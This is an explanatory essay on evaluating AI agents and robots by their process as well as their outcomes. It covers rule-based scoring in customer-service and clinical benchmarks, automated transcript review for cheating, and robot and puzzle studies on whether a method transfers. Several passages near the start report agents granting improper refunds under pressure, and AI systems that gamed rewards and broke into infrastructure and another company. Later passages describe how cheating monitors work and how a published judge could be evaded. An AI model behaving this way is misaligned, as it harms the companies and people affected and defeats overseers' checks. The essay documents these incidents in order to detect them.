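Measuring foot stumble would probably not have caught the blind A1's hard landings, because the force in them is mostly vertical. Sun and colleagues' training reward has a separate deduction for vertical forces above 500 newtons, which covers hard landings. A trace contains evidence of many kinds of harm, but the evaluator has to decide which ones to look for.

Agents can do harm whether they pass or fail. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails because of a typo gets the same score as one that fails after deleting a branch of the project. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

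More serious harm has occurred outside simulated tests. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures how often agents take planted opportunities to cheat, cites an incident documented by OpenAI in which AI systems compromised research infrastructure and then broke into a separate company. Reward gaming, the pursuit of a high score by unintended means, contributed to the incident. Whether such a run passes or fails, its score doesn't show that the break-in happened.

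### When the process is part of the job

In some work, a correct result is only part of what the customer, the employer or the law requires. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank about a payment they did not authorise. Under US rules, a bank that requires written confirmation of a spoken report must tell the customer so at the time and say where to send it. Two agents could file identical disputes, but only one might give this notice. A test that examined only the bank's records would pass both, even though the other agent's customer might never learn that the bank required written confirmation.

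The benchmark contains 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Yu and colleagues turned regulations into 53 rule cards. Each card specifies when a rule applies, what the agent must do and what evidence should appear in the trace. They score outcome and process separately, and use the term *false-pass* for a run that passes on outcome but fails on process.

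Seven language models produced 840 runs. The outcome was correct in 69.3% of the runs, but only 13.8% also passed on process. The other 55.5% were false-passes, runs that reached the correct outcome but broke at least one rule. They made up four out of five apparently successful runs. Counting process also changed the models' ranking.

These figures depend heavily on strict scoring, in which failing one requirement of any severity fails the whole run. An agent that met each of eight independent requirements 82% of the time would meet all eight in only about 20% of runs. An agent that ignores the rules could have the same low pass rate as one that usually follows each of them, so a bank would need the results for individual rules to tell them apart. Yu and colleagues also caution that a false-pass is a failure under the benchmark's rules, not a legal finding, and the experts who reviewed the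 rule cards were software engineers.

Clinical auditors also have to be able to defend how they reached an answer. They review a patient's record to settle a question, such as whether the patient suffered kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 25 such questions, with 30 cases of each drawn from real anonymised records. The agent can answer yes or no, or say that the record lacks the necessary data or is medically ambiguous.

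For each question, clinicians listed steps the agent must take and steps it must not take. For example, an agent must not treat the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it happened. In the kidney case, that mistake would put the 48-hour window in the wrong place, even if the answer came out right. An agent also must not infer a medical event from an administrative code alone.

*Defect-free accuracy* gives credit for a correct answer only if the agent took no prohibited step:

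$$\text{defect-free accuracy}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]\,(1-\tau_i)$$

$R$ is the number of runs that produced a readable report, $\hat y_i$ is the agent's answer, $y_i$ is the reference answer, and $\tau_i$ is 1 if the agent took a prohibited step and 0 otherwise.

The 16 systems tested answered between 65.3% and 76.1% of cases correctly. Counting only the correct answers reached without a defect lowered their accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed their ranking. For the worst affected, about one correct answer in five involved a prohibited step. Some of these defects also cast doubt on competence, because an agent that takes a diagnosis from an administrative code has not shown that it can investigate a record.

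The reference answers are imperfect. Three AI systems produced them, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 70 cases, and the reference matched their answer in 64. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them, so perfect agreement with the reference was unlikely.

### How automated review works

A single trace can be as long as a novel, and an evaluation may produce thousands, so evaluators increasingly have language models read them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a typical system:

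1. The evaluators write a rubric of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. They add an "other" category for anything new.
2. They give several language models the rubric, the full trace, the original score and the intended solution.
3. Each reviewing model lists any cheating it finds, with a reason, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence from 1 to 10.
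4. The system combines the results. For its published figures, CAISI used cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

The message numbers let a person go straight to the evidence, which matters because most alarms about a rare behaviour can be false even when the reviewer is good. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs contain cheating, and a reviewer catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the honest runs. It will find 27 real cases and raise about 100 false alarms.

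The two usual measures of a reviewer's quality are precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the reviewer flags. Kirgis and colleagues measured both for the airline tasks, using their own manual judgements as the standard.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
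| A separate team at Amazon, checking by hand | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The language models missed almost nothing but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 sound tasks. The models are therefore good for choosing what people should read but less suitable for making the final decision. The human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so the manual standard is also open to dispute.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a reviewing model that flags too many traces, because people can dismiss false alarms but will never see the cases the model misses. The evaluators then read the flagged traces, save their judgements for later checks, and refine the rubric. When reviewing models disagree, the cause is often an unclear rule. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when they were given the intended solution. The answers to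 security puzzles can be hidden in so many places that, without it, ordinary solutions looked suspicious. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the finished rubric on traces that nobody used to write it.

CAISI has since contributed to a paper with AISI and others that describes this process in more detail. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the paper includes case studies using Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching traces.

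*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* adds a second judge that argues against the first. The second judge tries to show a violation if the first accepts a pass, and checks the cited evidence if the first rejects it. Terminal-Bench lets the companies that submit agents challenge its judge's findings, and plans to publish the judge so they can check their own runs first. Publishing it is fair to honest companies, but would also help a dishonest one find what the judge misses.

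Reviewers can be biased too. The judge in CliniCARE-Bench is GPT-5.5, which also powers one of the systems it grades. It reads very long traces in pieces and counts a step as taken if any piece appears to contain it, so an agent with a very long trace has more chances to be wrongly flagged. Because an agent's description of its own work may be unreliable, the judge credits a claim about method only if the recorded tool calls support it.

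Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that reviewing logs only replaces one evaluation problem with another, since evaluators must now evaluate the reviewer and pay for the review. They reply that finding a particular behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. Their precision figures support a modest version of this reply, in which language models do most of the reading and people check what they find.

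### Legitimate alternative routes

Even a clear, objective rubric can penalise an agent for being resourceful, because an evaluator who had one solution in mind may have forbidden too much.

CAISI ran into this problem on CVE-Bench, whose original instructions barred agents from looking up any further information about a vulnerability. CAISI thought agents should be free to download and study a program's source code, as human researchers often do. The new rules allow this but forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attacks, and they state that crashing the server by other means will count as failure. The reviewing models also raised fewer false alarms once they had the clearer rules.

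Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by listing prohibited steps and accepting any method that avoids them. Under defect-free accuracy, for example, an agent that answers correctly by a method the clinicians didn't anticipate still gets full credit if it takes none of the prohibited steps.

A list of prohibitions has weaknesses of its own. An agent that guesses without investigating may break no rule and be right by luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also report a process score that includes the required steps:

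$$S=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_m w_m z_m}{\sum_{m:\,w_m>0}w_m}\right)$$

Each step $m$ on the clinicians' list has a weight $w_m$, positive for required steps and negative for prohibited ones, and $z_m$ is 1 if the agent took the step. An agent that guesses scores low because it has done few of the required checks. An agent that took a sound but unexpected route might also score low, which is a good reason to report this score separately and not use it to cancel credit for a correct answer.

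When the process is part of the job, evaluators have to score its steps, but they should require only what the job requires. Yu and colleagues check that the bank's agent gives the notice before asking the customer to confirm the draft. The regulation says the bank must give it when the customer makes the report. An agent that gave the notice just after asking for confirmation, in the same conversation, would fail the benchmark, although the bank might well have met its obligation. The order of the two messages is convenient to check, but evaluators should look at such failures before calling them violations.

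The same care applies to robots. Siekmann and colleagues' blind biped relied on bumping against risers to climb stairs, and a foot-stumble score would count many of those bumps as faults. They may be faults if the robot carries glassware, but if it carries laundry, they may be an acceptable way to find the next step. In that case, an evaluator should penalise them only if they damage the robot, the stairs or the load.

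## Does the method of success predict success elsewhere?

An owner who tolerates a robot bumping into the stairs at home may still want to know whether it will manage the stairs at a friend's house. If the bumping doesn't help predict that, there is little practical reason to check for it, unless it causes damage or the job requires a particular method. People who would score only outcomes tend to think that a good enough test score makes the method irrelevant, while people who examine process disagree.

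### A forecast as a sum over methods

A system may pass a test in more than one way. Let $w_m$ be the share of its passes that come from method $m$. Let $t_m$ be the method's *transfer rate*, the fraction of those passes that the system would repeat after the conditions change. Then

$$P(\text{success after the change}\mid\text{pass before it})=\sum_m w_m t_m$$

In an invented example, a warehouse robot arm gets 60% of its test passes by finding the object by sight and 40% by repeating a memorised movement. After the shelves are rearranged, sight still works 95% of the time and the memorised movement 10% of the time. The forecast success rate on the tasks the arm passed is therefore $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.10=0.61$, or 61%. For a second arm with the same test score but a 90/10 mix, the forecast is 86.5%.

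If the two transfer rates were equal, the mix would not matter. A buyer could also ignore the mix if it were the same for every arm, because the buyer would know from earlier arms how far scores usually fall. The disagreement is therefore about how much transfer rates differ in practice and how much the mix varies between systems with similar scores.

Research on image recognition made the first of these differences well known. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises findings that networks tend to learn whichever features are easiest, such as the background, and so may classify the same object differently in new surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues had grouped many such cases as "shortcut learning" in 2020. But they count a rule as a shortcut only if it fails under harder conditions, so their definition can't show whether the method of success predicts success elsewhere.

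### Robot arms that replay a movement

Better evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. Developers usually compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, and only very slightly.

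Three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, attempted altered versions of the standard tasks, with 50 attempts per task. On the standard versions, the models succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the objects started in different positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. Changes to the objects' appearance, the wording or the background lowered success rates less, though the effect varied between models.

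Zhou and colleagues also observed how the arms moved. When they swapped the salad dressing for a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the air where it usually stood. An instruction reading "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real one. They did not count how often these behaviors occurred. Even so, anyone who saw an arm grasp at the empty spot could have predicted that it would miss the bottle if someone moved it.

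*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows percentage success rates for four models that scored similarly on the original tasks.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | UniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 50.3 | 6.6 |
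| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 25.3 | 79.4 |
| Objects rearranged | 77.1 | 72.3 | 34.3 | 70.4 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. One has a camera on the arm's wrist and an outside camera that watches the scene, while the other has only the outside camera. Their original scores are within two points of each other, but they score 43 points apart when the outside camera is moved. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the outside camera and found that three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. Knowing which camera a model relied on would have greatly improved a forecast of these results.

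Rewording the instructions hurt performance surprisingly little, so Fei and colleagues suspected that some models weren't using them. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its score barely changed on one group of tasks and dropped substantially only on the longest tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object.

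Ignoring the instruction therefore still works very well when the instruction is reworded, but hardly ever when the request itself changes. How well a method transfers depends on the kind of change, so it makes little sense to call a method robust in general.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a benchmark that gives robot arms new instructions in familiar scenes. It separates two reasons for failure by recording both whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction and whether the arm completes the task. An arm that is asked for the tomato sauce and touches it but drops it needs a better grip, while one that brings the soup instead needs to follow instructions better.

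More recent models have the same kinds of hidden difference. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks altered in 22 ways, at three strengths, and matched every altered run to an unaltered run of the same task. The models' scores ranged from 79% to 97% on the unaltered tasks and from 39.7% to 62.7% on the altered ones. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% on the unaltered tasks, but 57.4% and 49.7% respectively on the altered ones.

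Individual changes produced much larger differences. When Chen and colleagues cut off the arm's readings of its own position, three models kept at most 7% of their normal success at the strongest setting, while the other four did about as well there as at the mildest, or slightly better. When they added distracting text to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA almost always failed, while the other five kept around 60–73% of their normal success. The text could not have affected a model that completely ignored its instructions, so "ignores language" is too simple a description of OpenVLA-OFT, and a forecast based on it would have been wrong.

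### Puzzles solved by unintended rules

The robot studies mostly infer a model's method from the mistakes it makes after a change. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state their method along with each answer.

The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles based on 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Three models from 2025 received the grids as arrays of digits, one digit per colour, and returned an answer grid and a rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those the puzzle's designers had intended, those that fitted all the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.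 Four of the researchers independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent digits, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, although the digits were meant only as labels for colours.

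OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it could also run code, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures instead of digits. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison is rough because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

Their data also allow a direct estimate of transfer rates. An intended rule and an unintended one both fit the examples, and the new grid shows which still works. Their published percentages imply the following figures:

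| Model | Rules that fit the examples | Share intended | New grid correct, intended rule | New grid correct, unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 412 | 67% | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 326 | 68% | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 346 | 80% | 77% | 36% |

For o3, the sum over methods is $0.67\times0.96+0.33\times0.55\approx0.82$. Someone who knew which kind of rule o3 had found could replace that 82% forecast with 96% or 55%. The gap of about 40 points in all three models is good evidence that method matters, but part of it may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles. A hard puzzle could make a model more likely both to find an odd rule and to make a mistake on the new grid.

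The digits also allow a test that doesn't require reading any rules. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with punctuation marks and ran a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the related ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. A rule such as "keep the largest number" can't work on punctuation marks, so accuracy should fall if some successes had depended on such rules. But unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for the model to process.

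A model's method varies more between runs than the formula might suggest. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, and the model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54–56% of cases. An evaluator can therefore learn from one run what the system did that time, but needs several to estimate how often it uses each kind of rule.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) found a similar inconsistency in how models use a single rule. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, it asked five models to write the rule as a program, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The three proprietary models produced the correct grid for 84–89% of the puzzles, but the five models passed all five further tests on only 21–58% of puzzles. Some of that drop is expected, since five tests give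 a model more chances to fail than one. However, a model that had found the intended rule and written it as a correct program often failed to use it again. When its answer to another test was wrong, the answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar scores for producing grids, but Gemini's rate of passing all five tests on a puzzle was 20.6 percentage points higher.

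### When the ordinary score is enough

There is also strong evidence that evaluators can sometimes predict success elsewhere without checking how a model succeeded. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared models on several image tasks, such as recognising objects, identifying wild animals and classifying satellite photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test strongly predicted accuracy on data from new conditions, across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Someone choosing among such models could do well by picking the one with the highest score on the ordinary test.

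Even the robot arms follow this pattern to some extent. Across Chen and colleagues' seven models, scores before and after the changes have a correlation of about 0.85, or 0.74 without the weakest model. The sample is small, and a correlation is more useful for ranking models than for predicting each one's score. A buyer could not have used it to predict that a score of 97% would fall to 63%. The ranking can also be badly wrong. In Fei and colleagues' study, the model π0-fast scored 85.5% on the original tasks and 61.6% on the altered benchmark, while UniVLA scored 95.2% and 42.9%.

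Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for classifying tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one way the relationship can fail, using handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the answer. When some training labels were wrong and the models trained until they fitted even those, accuracy on the ordinary test no longer reliably predicted accuracy on digits with less helpful colours. The relationship returned when the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training earlier. An evaluator who sees only a finished model's score may not know whether the relationship holds for that model.

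When every system gets full marks, ordinary scores can't help predict how the systems will differ elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language-model-style networks on artificial tasks that several rules could solve perfectly. The rules gave different answers on new kinds of input. The researchers predicted which rule each network would follow from its *attention patterns* on the ordinary data, which show how much weight it gives to each part of the input. This is unusually clean evidence that information about process can improve a forecast when the systems' scores are identical.

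However, disabling some of the patterns showed that they suppressed the rule they predicted. A feature can therefore be a reliable sign of a method without being part of it. Signs that do play a causal role may hold up better under new conditions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to predict whether language models' answers would be correct on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar data, predictions based on causal mechanisms beat those based on features chosen without regard to cause.

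### When the intended method is the fragile one

Even if method matters, the intended method does not always transfer best, as walking robots show. Fog, dust, reflections and poor light can all mislead a depth sensor, and Miki and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the most robust walking controllers until then had used proprioception alone. Their own controller also used sight and could fall back on touch when they covered its sensors, but sight gave it new ways to fail. Sanghvi notes that it sometimes tried to walk around a step instead of climbing it, which a robot without sight could hardly do.

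*CAP* (2026) compares several humanoid controllers in simulation, first with clean depth images and then with heavily corrupted ones. Hiking and PIE, two earlier controllers, use the depth images throughout. The third uses them until it classifies them as unreliable, then walks without them. Each cell gives the success rate with clean images, followed by the rate with corrupted ones.

| Controller | Stairs | Platforms | Gaps | Hurdles |
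|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 92.3% / 70.0% | 93.7% / 45.4% | 96.3% / 1.7% | 83.0% / 73.4% |
| PIE | 98.7% / 95.7% | 95.8% / 84.3% | 99.8% / 96.7% | 97.4% / 76.8% |
| Switches to blind walking | 94.4% / 80.6% | 96.1% / 0% | 91.0% / 0% | 92.7% / 0% |

On stairs with corrupted images, the controller that stopped using the images did better than Hiking, which kept relying on them. But the same controller failed every attempt at the other three obstacles, where a robot has to see what is ahead. The comparison may be a little unfair to the switching controller, which had trained with only ordinary sensor noise, while the other two had trained with corrupted images.

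PIE did better than both, so the corrupted images were more of a problem for Hiking's way of using vision than for vision in general. The paper's own controller learned to reconstruct a clean depth image from a corrupted one, and its average success fell only from 99.6% to 97.9%. Methods that use vision can transfer at very different rates, so an evaluator who wants to predict success elsewhere may have to find out how a robot handles a bad image as well as whether it uses a good one.

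Engineers have also tried to keep the advantages of both methods. *VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a humanoid robot one policy that uses vision and one that doesn't, plus two estimators that predict how well each policy will do over the next few moments. When the predicted performance of the vision policy drops, the robot switches to the blind one. The estimators receive only the robot's joint and body readings, so faulty visual input can't mislead them directly.

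Learning that a robot relies on its camera may therefore give a buyer with foggy stairs a reason to lower the forecast, but it gives a buyer whose site has gaps in the floor a reason to raise it.

### Testing under the new conditions

The buyer with foggy stairs could test the robot on them. A few hundred attempts would give a direct estimate of the total in the formula, without identifying the methods or measuring their separate transfer rates. When an evaluator knows the conditions in advance and can reproduce them safely and cheaply, testing in those conditions is usually better than inspecting the process and reasoning about what might happen.

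Repeated testing can also show that a model's rule is unreliable without anyone reading the rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the original three. The best openly available model tested got 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

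Direct tests cover only the changes that somebody thought to include. According to *ΔWAM* (2026), π0.5 now scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus and the paper's own model scores 87.8%, though moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on a different set of changes, and it scored 62.7%. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but a buyer who had seen only the 85.7% figure would probably have expected too much.

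Training can make this problem worse. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. The training raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% on tests with the camera moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% on tests where the arm started in a different pose. Once developers train for the changes in a test, the score becomes a poorer guide to how the model handles other changes.

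Conditions also change together. Let $s_{00}$ be a model's success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ its rates with each of two changes alone, and $s_{11}$ its rate with both. If each change removed the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present, then

$$s_{11}=\frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

If two changes affect success independently, a model that succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time with either change alone should succeed 40% of the time with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, and consistently found lower success than this rule predicts. Evaluators therefore can't safely infer a combination's effect from tests of each change alone. Testing every combination isn't practical either. Seven kinds of change, each absent or present at one of five strengths, make $6^7$, or about 280,000,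 conditions. At 2,000 one-minute runs per condition, a single robot would need more than a thousand years.

Rare conditions are easy to miss even in long trials. If one delivery in 10,000 involves ice on the stairs, a trial of 1,000 deliveries has only about a 10% chance of including any. An evaluator who thinks of ice can put some on the stairs, but testing whether a robot avoids falling on a child requires a dummy or a simulator. A simulator may leave out whatever would cause the accident. Ren and colleagues point out that simulators can't include everything a robot might encounter, and that the contact they model is mostly limited to rigid objects.

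Knowing the method is most useful in these cases. It can suggest which combinations to test first, and sometimes it makes a test unnecessary. For example, a robot with no information about the ground ahead will step into an open manhole in its path, regardless of its score on stairs.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that understanding a model's internal workings could help predict its behaviour where labelled test data are scarce, but acknowledges that detecting failures to generalise remains a major difficulty. The analysis may also stop working under new conditions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, describes the hope that reading a model's internal features could serve as a "test set for safety". This would work only if the features kept their meaning outside the data used to find them. The study found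 some encouraging signs, but warns against inferring much from them. For example, some features identified using only text also responded to images of the same things.

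## Can an evaluator tell which method was used?

Evaluators can check a system's method only if they can identify it, and people who would score results alone often doubt that anyone can. Evaluators can look for evidence in three main ways: by changing the system's inputs and watching whether its behaviour changes, by reading information out of its internal state, or, if the system is a language model, by reading what it writes about its reasoning.

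### Corrupting a robot's map

An *input intervention* removes, corrupts or shifts an input to see whether behaviour depends on it. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports several on a humanoid robot's controller. The controller receives a recording of a person moving on flat ground, such as walking, dancing or doing a backflip, and has to reproduce the movement on uneven ground. Its only advance information about the ground is a map of the ground's height at 187 points spaced 10 cm apart, covering about 1.6 by 1 metres around the robot.

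In simulation, the controller attempted each of five kinds of movement 30 times on each of eleven terrains (slopes, boxes and stairs) and completed 94.0% of the 1,650 trials. Wang and colleagues then froze the controller and repeated the trials, changing only the map.

| Map the controller received | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| Correct | 94.0% |
| Up to 100 ms late, up to 30% of cells missing, or random height errors of about 4 cm | 89% or more |
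| 200 ms late | 83.1% |
| Zeroed | 69.2% |
| Shuffled | 58.1% |

Wang and colleagues zeroed the map by setting every cell to the height of flat ground, so the controller received false information that there was nothing to step over, rather than no information. The loss of 24.8 percentage points shows that the true heights mattered to many successes. But a controller could lose that much even if it used the map crudely, for example by lifting its feet higher everywhere whenever any cell was raised.

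Shuffling the map's heights tests whether a controller uses the map only as a sign of rough ground. Shuffling changes only the positions of the heights, so the map still contains as much raised ground, and such a controller would do about as well with it. This controller did much worse, so it depends on where the heights are.

Wang and colleagues conclude that wrong terrain information hurts performance more than no information. But both maps were wrong, and the controller had seen flat ground in training. A shuffled staircase looks like a field of spikes, so some of the extra failures may have come from the unfamiliar input.

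Another test avoids that difficulty. They slid the whole map along the robot's path, so it still looked like ordinary terrain but showed the obstacle in the wrong place. The point where the robot lifted its foot moved with the map. A strange input might make a robot stumble, but it would be unlikely to make it step over an obstacle exactly where the map had put it. The controller also began to adjust its movement about 0.34 seconds before the foot would have reached the obstacle, or about 0.4 metres away at walking speed, so touch can't explain the correction.

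Because the trials were the same with the correct and the zeroed map, the results also limit how many of the successes needed a correct map. Let $a=0.940$ be the completion rate with the correct map and $b=0.692$ the rate with the zeroed one. If the differences aren't due to chance, the share of successes that would have become failures lies between

$$\frac{a-b}{a}\approx 26\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-b}{a}\approx 33\%$$

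So roughly seven in ten successes would have happened even if the map had shown flat ground. The controller may still have used the map on those trials. Miki and colleagues' robot completed the same two steps with its sensors covered and uncovered, but it walked differently when they were covered. An evaluator who records only whether the task succeeded after an intervention will miss such changes.

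An input intervention also can't show which feature of the input matters. To distinguish a robot that looks for gaps from one that looks for yellow tape in front of them, the evaluator would have to move the tape without moving the gap.

### A map that made no difference

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the controller that received the same map through the same network but learned from different examples. The main controller learned from human movements that a program had adjusted to fit the terrain, raising the feet to meet each step. The other version learned from the original flat-ground movements, and its reward penalised departures from them, even those the terrain required. It completed only 23.4% of the terrain trials, and zeroing its map barely reduced its performance.

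This robot has a sensor but gains nothing from it, and an evaluator who checked only the parts list would count it as perceptive. Some caution is needed, though, because controllers trained without any map completed about 20% of the trials, probably the easy ones, so this version's score had little room to fall. The robot may have responded to the map in small ways that never changed the outcome.

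How the blind controllers were trained mattered a great deal. In their first submission, Wang and colleagues reported that removing the map made the training reward collapse to 3.6, far below every other version. They have since withdrawn the comparison. The full controller had begun its last stage of training with skills copied from a teacher, while the blind one had started from nothing, on difficult stepping-stone terrain. Nobody could tell how much of the collapse came from losing the map and how much from losing the head start.

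Their replacement comparisons are fairer but still don't isolate the map's effect. One blind controller, which had neither the teacher nor the adjusted movements, completed 19.5% of the trials. Another, which had copied the teacher but had not gone through the final stage of training, completed 21.8%. The only two versions that differ in a single respect are the main controller and the one that learned from unadjusted movements, and both receive the map.

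The intervention on the frozen controller doesn't have this problem, because it compares the controller with itself. It also shows how badly a weak blind baseline can mislead an evaluator. If the evaluator estimates the blind pass rate from the controller trained from scratch, the likelihood ratio for one completed trial is $0.940/0.195\approx4.8$. The ratio falls to $0.940/0.692\approx1.4$ if the baseline is instead the main controller with a zeroed map, which also has no useful information about the terrain.

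All these figures come from simulation. Wang and colleagues demonstrated 35 kinds of movement on a real robot but did not run repeated trials, so nobody knows how much a corrupted map would reduce the robot's performance.

### Removing one sensor at a time

An earlier experiment shows how the result depends on what is removed and what replaces it. In *Learning Perceptual Locomotion on Uneven Terrains using Sparse Visual Observations*, Acero, Yuan and Li (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot that sensed the ground through only eleven depth readings, taken along rays that fanned out from straight down (ray 1) to 60 degrees forward (ray 11). With all eleven working, the robot succeeded on 92–100% of its stair trials, depending on its speed.

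The researchers disabled rays by fixing their readings at the minimum value, 10 cm. On flat ground, rays 8 to 11 hit the floor about 45 to 87 cm ahead. Disabling any one of these four changed success rates by less than five percentage points, but disabling all four cut success on stairs to 40–55%. The robot usually failed as it approached the descent or on the way down.

An evaluator who had only removed the four rays one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered. Neighbouring rays carry similar information, so the robot could do without any one of them as long as the others worked. The same thing can happen with two cameras, or with a document that an agent can find in two places.

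When the researchers disabled any of rays 1 to 7, the robot failed on every terrain. They explain that the policy has no memory, so it relies heavily on what it senses near its front feet. That is plausible, but the failures could also come from the 10 cm reading that replaced the real ones. The sensor is about 50 cm above the ground, so a 10 cm reading falsely indicates an object right in front of it. The failures show that the policy responds to those rays, but not that it depends on them to succeed. Replacing the readings with the values for flat ground would have better tested whether it does.

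Another test is to add increasing amounts of noise to the readings. Random errors of up to 7 cm (one standard deviation) left the success rate on stairs at 100%, but it fell to 73% at 11 cm and 52% at 15 cm. A steady decline like this is good evidence of dependence on the readings, because it doesn't come from a single odd replacement value.

### Reading terrain from a blind robot's memory

Input interventions work less well on a blind robot, which has no camera to cover and can't walk without readings from its joints. An evaluator who wants to know whether such a robot builds an internal representation of the terrain has to look inside the controller.

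Pan and colleagues trained SWAQ, a blind policy for a humanoid robot, in simulation. Training moved the robots to harder terrain as they improved. Their average terrain level peaked at 5.54 for SWAQ, compared with 5.89 for a policy that received a height map. These scores are so close that an evaluator would find it hard to tell from them which policy was blind.

The SWAQ network has a memory that summarises its recent sensor readings and actions. During training, a decoder used this summary to predict, one time step ahead, the robot's speed, its sensor readings and the height of the ground at 54 points. Training adjusted the memory both to improve these predictions and to make the robot walk better. The decoder plays no part in choosing actions on the finished robot.

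The researchers used the decoder to follow a single climb, much as Miki and colleagues had displayed their own controller's estimate of the ground. When the left foot first hit a step, the decoded slope jumped to about 10 degrees, while the true slope was about 17. The decoded ground still looked almost flat. Over the next 0.4 seconds, the estimate rose past 29 degrees as the right foot also hit the step. It moved back towards the true value once the robot had a foot on the first step, about a second after the impact.

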